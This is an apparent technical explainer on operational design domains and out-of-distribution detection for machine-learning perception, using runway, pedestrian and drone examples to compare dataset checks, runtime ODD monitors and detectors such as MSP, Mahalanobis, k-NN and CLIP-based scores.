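Experts helped sort the image content that people use to recognise a runway into three groups. Primary concepts, such as the four-sided shape and the main markings, must be present for the object to count as a runway. Secondary concepts, such as a control tower or tyre marks, can support a detection, but the component has to work without them. Tertiary concepts, such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation, should make no difference. The lists vary with distance because the markings are not visible from a few kilometres away.

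This sorting also helps with testing. For a pedestrian, the body's shape would be primary and the shadow at the feet at most secondary, so a component that can't detect a pedestrian without the shadow has a fault, even if it scores well on sunny streets. The team can use the tertiary list to choose what to vary in the test set while expecting the same answers.

### Checking the images against the ODD

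Once the ODD exists, an assessor can check a dataset for completeness, relevance, accuracy and balance. Completeness means that the data cover every permitted condition, and relevance means that every image falls within those conditions. Accuracy means that the labels are correct. Balance concerns how often each condition appears. Cappi and colleagues include it under "representativeness", which requires the data to match a specified distribution.

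They checked LARD, an open dataset for runway detection built by Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023). Its training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 other runways, plus about a hundred frames from real landing videos. Ducoffe and colleagues chose a few hundred training images per runway because thousands would have been nearly alike, while a few dozen would have missed extreme positions.

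To check completeness, Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft's positions and found that the training images span the whole cone. Plots like this can miss combinations. If the pedestrian data contain dusk and rain but never rain at dusk, separate charts of light and weather both look complete. Five conditions with four values each give 1,024 combinations, which is usually too many to collect data for. Requiring every pair of values from different conditions to occur at least once means covering only 160 pairs, and would expose the missing rain at dusk.

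A dataset can also be complete for an ODD that is too narrow. The first LARD dataset covered only airports with a single runway, but Bougacha and colleagues report that airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. ISO 34503, a standard for describing the ODDs of automated vehicles, has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the real conditions a system may meet. A dataset's completeness for the ODD does not measure how much of the target operational domain the ODD covers.

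Relevance was LARD's weak point. Dario and colleagues found only 64% of the training images they checked inside the cone. One likely reason is that Ducoffe and colleagues generated the approaches by adding Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, to the centre of each range. Small excesses also add up across six quantities. If each independently stayed within its range 93% of the time, all six would do so only 65% of the time, though six separate histograms would show little wrong. The rotations also interact. Bougacha and colleagues note that rolling and then pitching the aircraft changes its yaw relative to the runway. The team should therefore test each image against all the limits together.

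Software labels synthetic images by computing where the runway's corners appear, which requires correct coordinates for those corners. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database whose corner positions are usually off by a few metres, enough to make a label unusable. The same coordinates also fall at slightly different spots in different image sources, so the researchers had to calibrate a separate set for each source.

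Cappi and colleagues checked balance by comparing the training set with the test set, which they assumed represented the ODD. The two matched well on features such as the size and shape of the box around the runway. This is weak evidence, because nearly all the images in both sets came from the same generator. In the few real frames, runways lay more towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were placed in the cockpits. Cappi and colleagues leave the question of whether synthetic images represent real ones well enough to future work.

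The right balance of conditions in a dataset depends on its purpose. A training set may deliberately contain a higher proportion of dusk images than the car will encounter on the road, so that the component has enough to learn from. A test set with the same imbalance gives a misleading average unless the team reweights the results.

### Reporting results by condition

The pedestrian component's overall error of about 1% combines 5% at dusk with 0.9% the rest of the time. Someone deciding whether the car may drive in December needs the dusk figure. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) often judge a model by its performance on its worst group instead of its average performance. One of their models, which identifies land use from satellite images, was right on 55.3% of the test images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those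 from Africa, although it had trained on images from both.

Breaking results down by operating condition leaves fewer test images in each group. If the test set has 30 images of rain at dusk and the component gets them all right, the true error rate in those conditions could still be as high as 10% at 95% confidence. For a group this small, reporting a wide interval or leaving the entry blank is more useful than reporting an error rate of zero.

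When a team tests many conditions, some will look bad by chance. If the true error is 1% in each of 20 conditions, and each is tested on 500 independent images, there is a nearly even chance that at least one will show an error of 2% or more. The team should choose the conditions from the ODD before seeing any results, and should test a suspicious condition again on new images before changing the component.

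It also helps to label a group of cases just outside the limits. Bougacha and colleagues label a runway "In ODD" if the aircraft's position and orientation meet all the limits for that runway, and "Extended ODD" if any of these values exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. They trained one detector to find only In ODD runways and another to find both kinds. Of the 8,178 Extended ODD runways in the test set, the second detector found 7,808. The first found 4,632 even though it had never had such runways as targets, so its performance declined beyond the boundary but did not collapse.

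The second detector looked clearly worse than the first when both were scored on In ODD runways alone, at 0.87 against 0.97 on a standard measure that penalises both missed runways and false detections. This was largely because the scoring counted the Extended ODD runways it found as false detections. The team behind the pedestrian component would also have to choose whether to count the detection of a person 35 pixels tall as false. Finding that person is outside the stated task, but it should not count as a mistake.

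### How far scores have fallen on new data

Most of the well-known measurements of performance under shift are several years old. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers, and tried to match the original as closely as possible. They collected 10,000 new images from the same photo-sharing site, uploaded in a similar period, and had online workers select them under the original instructions. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old images to 72.2% on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which means its error rate nearly tripled.

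They separated three possible causes. Let $\hat{R}$ and $\hat{R}'$ be the measured errors on the old and new images, and $P$ and $P'$ the distributions behind them. Then

$$\hat{R}' - \hat{R} = (\hat{R}' - R_{P'}) + (R_{P'} - R_P) + (R_P - \hat{R})$$

The first bracket is the effect of chance. With 10,000 new images, it is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence, which is far too little to explain the drop. The last bracket is the effect of years of tuning on the same test set. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, but they should have lost the most if tuning were the main cause, because they came after the most tuning. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones.

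That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two collections. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. A small difference in how people selected images had apparently made the new set harder.

The developers of the pedestrian component selected data in this way when they discarded blurred frames. Their score measures performance on sharp frames, but the car can't discard blurred ones while driving.

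Koh and colleagues studied larger changes, such as identifying tumours in tissue from a hospital that was absent from training, or animals in photographs from new wildlife cameras. Standard training gave substantially lower performance on the new data in all ten datasets, and existing methods for handling shift didn't close the gap. A large fall was one of their criteria for including a dataset, so this doesn't show that most shifts are harmful. They excluded several datasets in which the shift caused no appreciable fall, such as BDD100K, a set of driving images on which they tested object recognition across locations. A new city may therefore reduce a driving component's performance very little, and a team has to measure the effect.

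Artificial tests are a poor substitute for that measurement. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models can withstand artificial image corruptions and still fail when the dataset changes. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard photograph dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. A team that tests on artificial fog should also test on at least some images of real fog for comparison.

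These falls were measured on models from 2021 or earlier, so their sizes are a poor guide to how much performance a current component will lose. Performance still fell when conditions changed in 2026, at least for the compact detectors that Bougacha and colleagues trained. They rendered the same landing approaches with three virtual globes and two flight simulators, so runways and viewpoints stayed nearly the same while textures and lighting changed. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Detectors trained on Bing Maps or ArcGIS, which both drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain, did reasonably well on each other's images.

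Training on all five sources gave the best average result. For the pedestrian component, this suggests spending money on more camera models and more cities before recording more hours with the same three cars. But all five sources are synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detectors would do with a real camera.

### Monitoring the ODD in flight

If performance is acceptable only under certain conditions, the system should detect when it has left them. An ODD monitor does this by comparing measurements, usually from sensors other than the one that feeds the component, with the limits in the ODD. Engineers can read and verify its rules, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

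Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested one at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Their component looks for people on the landing pad of an air taxi, with a six-rotor drone standing in for the taxi. The ODD for the component is narrower than the conditions for the aircraft as a whole:

| Condition | Whole aircraft | Learned component |
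|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle from vertical | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

Each limit is a proxy for a property of the image. Altitude determines how many pixels a person covers, speed can cause motion blur, and the angle changes a person's apparent shape. The drone also had to stay within mapped boundaries on the airfield, where the background was fairly uniform. Torens and colleagues based the limits on the available training data and their own judgment.

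Even a simple limit can take some work to check. The drone's satellite positioning gives altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, not above the ground. The monitor therefore subtracts the terrain height given by a stored map, so any error in the map also affects the check.

In October 2022 they made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. Six of the flights broke at least one limit, for instance by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45°. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. On these images, the component found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Excluding the images taken outside the ODD raised these figures to 87% and 96%.

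The limits clearly separate conditions in which the component works fairly well from conditions in which it doesn't. How much the figures improve depends on the flight plan, and the improvement would be smaller for an operator who rarely leaves the ODD. Excluding an image removes any missed people in it from the count without finding them. They are safe only if the aircraft takes some other action when the monitor raises an alarm. Torens and colleagues had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, and calculated the improvement after the flights. Inside the ODD, the component still missed about one mannequin in eight, and an ODD monitor cannot prevent those misses.

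### Problems within the permitted conditions

On the twelfth flight, the drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, all within the limits. But Torens and colleagues had stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens, which measurements of altitude, speed and angle could not detect. They also computed four properties of each image. Three of them (brightness, saturation and entropy, a measure of how varied the grey levels are) were similar with and without the tape. Only the fourth, the amount of edges, differed clearly. It never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it.

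An ODD may also contain conditions that no onboard sensor measures. The runway ODD requires clear weather, but the ODD monitor that Dario and colleagues built checks only the six quantities of the landing cone, because the dataset does not record the weather. When they added fog, blur or noise to the test images, the aircraft's position and orientation stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect these changes.

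The sensors and software that feed the monitor can be wrong too. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a module that calculates the outside temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. The system would then treat a hot day of 30°C as 30°F, which is just below freezing.

Some of these gaps close if the monitor also checks the image. Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, developed a model for farm machinery that checks whether an image is good enough for the perception system to work safely. In a test on 1,592 images, some clear and others dirty, foggy, over-exposed or covered in raindrops, it separated safe from unsafe images with 97.6% to 98.9% accuracy, or about 18 to 38 mistakes. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of these were the more dangerous mistake of accepting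 an unsafe image.

The pedestrian car could check much of its ODD with ordinary equipment, but each check leaves something out.

| Condition in the ODD | What the car can measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 50 km/h | Wheel speed | A loose camera mounting blurs the image |
| Daylight | Time of day and light level | Low sun shines into the lens |
| No rain | A rain sensor on the windscreen | A lorry throws up spray that covers the camera |
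| Two named cities | Satellite positioning | A street has changed since the developers filmed it |

Adding sensors would help with most of the right-hand column but not with content, because people write an ODD in terms of general conditions and can't list every object that might appear. The rare traffic sign from the first section, for example, stands on a road the car is meant for. Hodge and colleagues point out that the ODD of a car meant to drive everywhere covers the whole real world, so an ODD monitor would have nothing to flag.

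Suppose the car is driving at 30 km/h at noon, on a dry street in one of its two cities, when someone steps out half hidden behind a mattress. Every measurement in the table is within its limits, so a monitor can flag the camera image only by comparing its content with that of the training images.

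## Choosing a detector for single images

To flag an image like that of the person behind the mattress, most OOD detectors use values that the perception component produces anyway. Suppose the pedestrian component is a neural network, which passes the image through a series of layers. The second-to-last layer outputs 2,048 numbers, the features $h(x)$. The last layer turns them into one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive values that add up to 1:

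$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD image as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector misses at the threshold where it wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution images.

### Scores from the component's output

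The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p_k$, and a low value flags the image as out-of-distribution. The maximum logit, $\max_k z_k$, and the energy, $E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, use the logits directly. For unfamiliar images, the maximum logit should be low and the energy should be high. All three scores take almost no computing time, and the team needs only in-distribution images to set the threshold.

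These scores can disagree. Suppose a version of the component has three classes (pedestrian, cyclist and neither) and outputs the following logits for two images.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | MSP after dividing the logits by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9, 0) | 0.73 | 10 | −10.3 | 0.44 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 3 | −3.1 | 0.40 |

MSP ranks the first image as more unfamiliar, while energy and maximum logit rank the second as more unfamiliar. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (1, 0, −9) would give the same 0.73 as (10, 9, 0). Energy also depends on their overall level. The first image might show a person wheeling a bicycle, with strong evidence for two classes, and the second might come from a mud-covered lens, with weak evidence for one class and none for the others. In that case, energy ranks them correctly. But a striped awning could also produce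 large logits for two classes, in which case MSP would be right, and the logits alone don't distinguish these cases.

The last column of the table shows the effect of temperature, a number by which some methods divide the logits before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 10, MSP ranks the two images in the opposite order. ODIN, a well-known method that uses temperature, also alters the image slightly before scoring it, which requires extra passes through the network.

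The choice between MSP, maximum logit and energy matters much less for a component with only two classes. Standard training adjusts the output weights of the two classes by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum keeps its small starting value. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights during training, reduces the sum further. The two logits are therefore close to $(a, -a)$. All three scores then depend only on the size of $a$ and rank the images identically. The team behind the yes-or-no pedestrian component would gain little from comparing the three scores.

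Several newer methods change the features before computing an energy score. ReAct clips unusually large features, and SCALE multiplies the features by a factor computed for each image. These methods add little running time, but they rely on a pattern in the component's features that depends on how the developers trained the component.

### Distances between features

A second family measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score uses the mean $\mu_c$ of the features in each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together around these means:

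$$d(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. If both are 5 away from their means, the first adds 0.25 to the score and the second adds 25.

The team has to run the training images through the component once to compute the means and the matrix. With 2,048 features, the matrix has about 4.2 million entries and takes up 17 megabytes. Scoring an image takes about one multiplication per entry. The score assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its mean. This assumption is doubtful for the pedestrian component, whose "no pedestrian" class includes empty ring roads, car parks and market stalls.

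Mahalanobis distance has two common refinements. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, which partly cancels the variation shared by every class. Mahalanobis++ first scales each feature vector to length 1.

The nearest-neighbour score (k-NN) doesn't need the clouds. It keeps the training images' features, also scaled to length 1, and measures the distance from the new image's features to the $k$-th closest:

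$$d_k(x) = \lVert \bar h(x) - \bar h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Storing the features of a million training images takes about 8 gigabytes, and comparing a new image with all of them takes 2 billion multiplications. A sample of 10,000 images needs a hundredth of the storage and computation. The sample should also be spread over many drives, because with $k = 50$ and 30 frames a second, less than two seconds of one drive can supply all 50 neighbours, and a scene the car passed once would then count as very familiar.

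ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the length $r(x)$ of the part of $h(x)$ that lies outside them. It then treats this leftover as evidence for an extra class, with a logit of $v = \alpha r(x)$. The constant $\alpha$ makes this logit as large, on average over the training images, as their highest ordinary logit. The score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

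$$s(x) = \frac{e^{v}}{e^{v} + \sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v+E(x))}}$$

ViM therefore ranks images by the sum of the leftover and the energy. With $v = 8$ for both images in the table, the score is 0.09 for the first and 0.99 for the second.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble consists of several versions of the component, trained separately from different random starting points. The detector averages their probabilities and measures how much they disagree. With $M$ members, and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread,

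$$H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}\Big) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the first term is the members' average uncertainty, and $I$ is the part due to their disagreement. If two members each give a 50% probability of a pedestrian, the total is 0.69 and $I$ is zero. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the total is still 0.69, but 0.37 of it comes from disagreement. A blurred figure at dusk might produce the first result, while an unfamiliar object is more likely to produce the second because nothing in training made the members agree about it.

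An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computing and memory of one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random neurons. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this in use, runs the network several times and compares the outputs. This saves memory but not time. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 20 runs in sequence take 200, while a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds.

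Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, 2024) conclude that the practical approximations are still either too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical use, though they expect this could change soon. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, 2021) are more positive about ensembles and cite a comparison in which ensembles performed strongly against safety-related requirements.

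Li and colleagues object that disagreement should shrink as the training set grows, even though OOD images don't become rarer. They classified airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a network trained on ImageNet, with a distribution over possible weights in the final layer. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single fixed model. Only the final layer varied in this experiment, so an ensemble whose members learn different features might keep disagreeing longer.

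### Autoencoders and generative models

A detector can also learn what the training images look like without using the component. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The detector's score is the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Training requires many in-distribution images but no labels, and each new image must pass through a second network. Ferreira and colleagues cite a simulated car in which this kind of detector detected weather changes early enough to anticipate the car's misbehaviour.

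Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an image is familiar. Li and colleagues added noise to close-up photographs of textures, then used a generative model trained on ImageNet to remove it. The model often restored the textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

Generative models that assign each image a probability density $p(x)$ sometimes assign higher density to OOD images than to their training images, so a detector that flags low-density images as unfamiliar can miss them. This can happen even if the model fits its training data perfectly.

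One reason is the difference between density and probability. Suppose the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The image with the highest density is a uniform grey, with every value 0. Its density is $e^{1536}$ times that of a typical image, but there are so many more noisy images that practically no draw is close to uniform grey. For the same reason, a model of street scenes may assign a higher density to an image of a street in thick fog than to a sharp image.

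Density also depends on the scale used to record the data. Storing brightness on a logarithmic scale multiplies each image's density by a different factor, which can reverse which of two images has the higher density even though neither image has changed. Some architectures also mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, so they give high densities to smooth images regardless of what the images show.

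Li and colleagues use single numbers instead of images to illustrate a more basic problem. In-distribution values come from a normal distribution centred on 0, and OOD values from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector using the true in-distribution density has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it flags values far from 0 on either side. A wrong model centred far below 0 flags only high values and reaches 0.92, the best possible. If the OOD values were centred on −2 instead, the same model would score 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on where the OOD inputs are, which a model of the training data can't show.

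The same conflict appeared in real models. As flow models, a type of generative model, got better at fitting photographs of faces, they eventually got worse at distinguishing faces from animals and vehicles.

### Training with examples of outliers

Outlier exposure gives the component some OOD images during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. The developers minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

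where $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. Once the component is in use, the detector can be plain MSP, so it costs almost nothing to run. The expense lies in collecting the outliers and retraining.

Li and colleagues used outliers to train a classifier of small photographs. Detection improved on most collections of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the training outliers. The classifier's accuracy also fell by over 10% on known objects whose appearance had changed, for instance through noise, blur or fog. A team that trains the pedestrian component with foggy streets as outliers may therefore get more alarms and more missed pedestrians in fog.

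Outlier exposure can also conflict with the correct label. The right answer for a deer on an empty road is "no pedestrian", but outlier exposure would train the component to assign 50% to each class. Adding a separate "something else" class avoids this, but it works only for outliers that resemble its training examples. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "something else". The network assigned bottles and cans to that class but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

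### Ranges and patterns of neuron values

A neuron-range monitor records the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a chosen layer takes on the training images, and raises an alarm if a new image produces a value outside that range. For 2,048 neurons, it stores 4,096 numbers and makes as many comparisons per image, so it is among the detectors that need the least memory and computation. Rahman and colleagues describe a version that instead records which neurons are active and counts how many differ from the patterns stored during training.

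One can estimate the false alarm rate in advance. If the $n$ training images and a new in-distribution image are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the $n+1$ values of a neuron is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. So the probability that the new value falls outside the recorded range is at most $2/(n+1)$. Across all 2,048 neurons, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 4% with 100,000 training images and 41% with 10,000. These limits don't hold for 100,000 consecutive frames from a few dozen drives, because those frames aren't independent.

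Such a monitor can miss an image whose neuron values are each within range but never occurred together in training. Recording separate ranges for each class or group of similar images reduces this problem but increases false alarms.

### Features from pretrained models

The pedestrian component only needs features that help produce its yes-or-no output. A general-purpose vision network, trained on a much wider range of images, produces features that distinguish many other things. The team can run its own training images through such a network and apply k-NN or Mahalanobis to the features, but the car then has to run a second network. One of the largest, DINOv3-7B, has about 7 billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, but much smaller ones exist.

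Vision-language models such as CLIP allow a detector to use words as well. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give the formulas for two such detectors. Both start with the similarity between an image $x$ and a phrase $t$,

$$a(x,t) = e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}$$

where $\cos(x,t)$ compares the model's numerical representations of the two. The first detector, MCM, applies a softmax to the similarities with the known class names and takes the maximum. The second, NegLabel, adds negative labels, which are words for things outside the known classes, and computes the share of the total similarity that belongs to the known names:

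$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c)+\sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

Suppose an image of a deer on the road has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with "a street with a pedestrian" and 0.26 with "an empty street". MCM gives it a score of 0.88, so the image looks familiar. If the negative labels include "a deer", with a cosine of 0.29, the two known labels account for only 5% of the softmax total, and NegLabel flags the image. NegLabel takes its negative labels from a lexical database, while a later method uses a language model to suggest plausible outliers.

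These detectors require no training images, but a foggy street still matches "an empty street", even if the component never trained on fog.

Pretraining also makes test results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found that detection performance rose suddenly when classifiers had been pretrained on a larger collection containing the same kinds of images as the OOD test set. If the pretraining data contained deer, the car benefits because the network has features for deer. But a good test result on deer doesn't show how the detector will handle objects that were absent from the pretraining data.

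### Building the detector in or keeping it separate

Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal detectors, which developers train as part of the component, from external ones, which developers can add later. A network trained to either answer or abstain has an internal detector. Training both abilities together can improve performance on a specific task, and the car needs only one network. But any change to the detector means retraining the component, which then needs a new validation score.

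An external detector, such as an autoencoder, reads only the image, so a different team can build it and its own tests stay valid when the perception component changes. However, it can't detect the component's particular weaknesses, and two networks trained on the same images may learn different features.

MSP, Mahalanobis and k-NN on the component's own features fall in between. They don't affect its answers, but they can't detect differences that its features don't capture. If training has discarded everything that distinguishes a deer from a bush, for example, no distance between the features will reveal the deer. The team must also recompute the stored features and reset the threshold after each retraining.

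Rahman and colleagues describe another option, a second network trained on examples of the component's successes and failures. This network predicts errors directly, but examples of failure are scarce. The pedestrian component's validation set contains only 100, none of them in fog.

For the pedestrian component, the team could begin with MSP and k-NN, which are easy to add. A separate network is worth adding only if it flags dangerous images that these two miss.

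### Rankings on public benchmarks

OpenOOD is a public project that compares detectors under the same rules. Its leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), lists six image-classification benchmarks and 40 methods. The accompanying paper, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), extended the comparison to ImageNet and large pretrained models.

Two of the six benchmarks use a "full-spectrum" setting, in which known objects with a changed appearance count as in-distribution. A detector therefore loses points for flagging a known object in fog, even though the pedestrian team may want that alarm.

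No method scores best on every dataset. *RankOOD* (2025) reports these AUROC values, in percent, for five OOD datasets commonly used with OpenOOD. The first two are "near" OOD, with classes similar to the known ones, and the rest are "far".

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.4 | 86.3 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| ODIN | 77.2 | 83.3 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
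| Mahalanobis | 58.4 | 65.5 | 75.0 | 79.3 | 69.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.2 | 84.9 | 90.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

ODIN does better than MSP on the far collections and worse on the near ones. On SSB-hard, Mahalanobis is barely better than chance, but subtracting the common variation raises it to about the same level as MSP.

The component's training also affects the ranking. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture and training set, ImageNet, but different training methods. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, so it was often not the best. *COSTARR* (2025) also chose SCALE as one of the two strongest existing detectors on ImageNet, along with NNGuide, which adjusts the confidence using stored training features. GRAM, which compares feature statistics across many layers, had an average rank of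 6.54 and varied less from network to network.

The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained another 21%. The network alone and the detector alone each explained far less. Training methods that made the network more accurate than the standard one tended to make detection slightly worse. Krumpl and colleagues consider the top-ranked methods usually reliable for networks trained in the standard way. For heavily customised training, they prefer methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as k-NN, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM. The pedestrian team should therefore compare detectors on its own component instead of adopting the one that ranks first on a leaderboard.

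Even the best detectors have trouble with new classes that look like known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 images from the ImageNet validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, although the original labellers had assigned them to one. They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The best of these combinations, relative Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3-7B, missed 64.4% of the images at a threshold that causes 5% false alarms. Even with vision-language models included, every combination they tried missed at least 51%. These images are unusually hard, since they had fooled the human labellers. For the pedestrian component, the equivalent would be shop-window mannequins and life-size posters.

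The 655 images also came from the same collection process as the in-distribution images. Other OOD collections come from different sources, so a detector may partly respond to differences in photographic style instead of new content. High scores on those collections may therefore be a poor guide to how well the detector finds new content in images from the same camera.

Tuning can inflate results further. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that benchmarks often supply OOD images for choosing a detector's settings, and that some methods fit their settings separately for each OOD dataset. Testing on other images from the same dataset doesn't reveal this inflation. In the earlier logit example, choosing a temperature of 1 or 10 decided which image looked more unfamiliar, so tuning the temperature on images from mud-covered lenses will give good results on such images. The paper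 instead holds out whole OOD datasets from tuning and scores the detector only on those. The pedestrian team could tune on mud and fog and then test on snow and deer.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores or more tuning can't fix these methods, because they measure something other than where an image came from. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of in-distribution and OOD images, and $\pi$ the share of OOD images in use. The probability that an image is OOD is then

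$$\Pr(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

MSP and energy measure the component's uncertainty about the class, while Mahalanobis and k-NN measure how unusual the features are. Neither quantity necessarily matches this probability.

Uncertainty about the class can mislead a detector, because classifiers are sometimes unsure about in-distribution images and confident about OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be right and the classifier is unsure. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with images of new classes, the AUROC was around 0.6. Classifiers were so confident about photographs of striped textures, which ImageNet has no class for, that detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, MSP missed 66.5% of OOD images on average at the usual 5% false-alarm rate.

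In one test of feature-based detection, researchers trained a network on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of the test images correctly. They then showed it photographs of dogs. Nothing in training had required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

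The oracle experiment measured how much of this problem remains even with information that no real detector has. Li and colleagues took the features of four ImageNet classifiers and trained a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate in-distribution from OOD features, using labelled examples of both. They tested it on new images from the same collections. On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the two. They call the remaining error irreducible, since the features apparently don't contain the information needed to separate them. For a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this error was still above 5% on one collection of new classes.

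Choosing the best number of feature directions for each OOD collection raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others, so a team can't choose them without knowing what OOD images to expect.

The oracle isn't a strict limit, however, because it separates the two groups with a flat boundary through the features of a single layer. A curved boundary, or features from earlier layers, might separate images that the oracle can't. The oracle could also look better than it should if it separates two collections by photographic style instead of content. The experiment is good evidence that features lose information, but it doesn't measure exactly how much.

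Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three detectors separated correctly classified images, misclassified in-distribution images and OOD images from one another. Their results also show that the first half of the objection doesn't apply to every score.

| Score | Correct vs. misclassified | Correct vs. OOD | Misclassified vs. OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| k-NN | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
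| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

As Li and colleagues say, MSP confuses difficult familiar images with OOD images. GRAM separates OOD images equally well from correctly classified and misclassified familiar images, so it can't be measuring only uncertainty about the class. It could still miss new objects whose features match those of known ones.

The strongest reply to the objection, which the same table supports, is that a detector can be useful without identifying where an image came from. If the car should slow down whenever the component is likely to be wrong, MSP is a better choice than GRAM for familiar images, because it flags many of the errors and GRAM flags them no better than chance. Ferreira and colleagues take this view and would judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. By that standard, a monitor succeeds when it flags a confusing but familiar image, and it does no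 harm if it fails to flag a foggy image that the component gets right.

This reply doesn't justify using a detector that misses confident errors. Li and colleagues trained a small two-class network on cars and trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks. Their examples with few classes also resemble the pedestrian component more than ImageNet does, since training for a yes-or-no decision does little to encourage features for anything else. This is a reason to train the component to identify other road users as well, or to use pretrained features in the detector.

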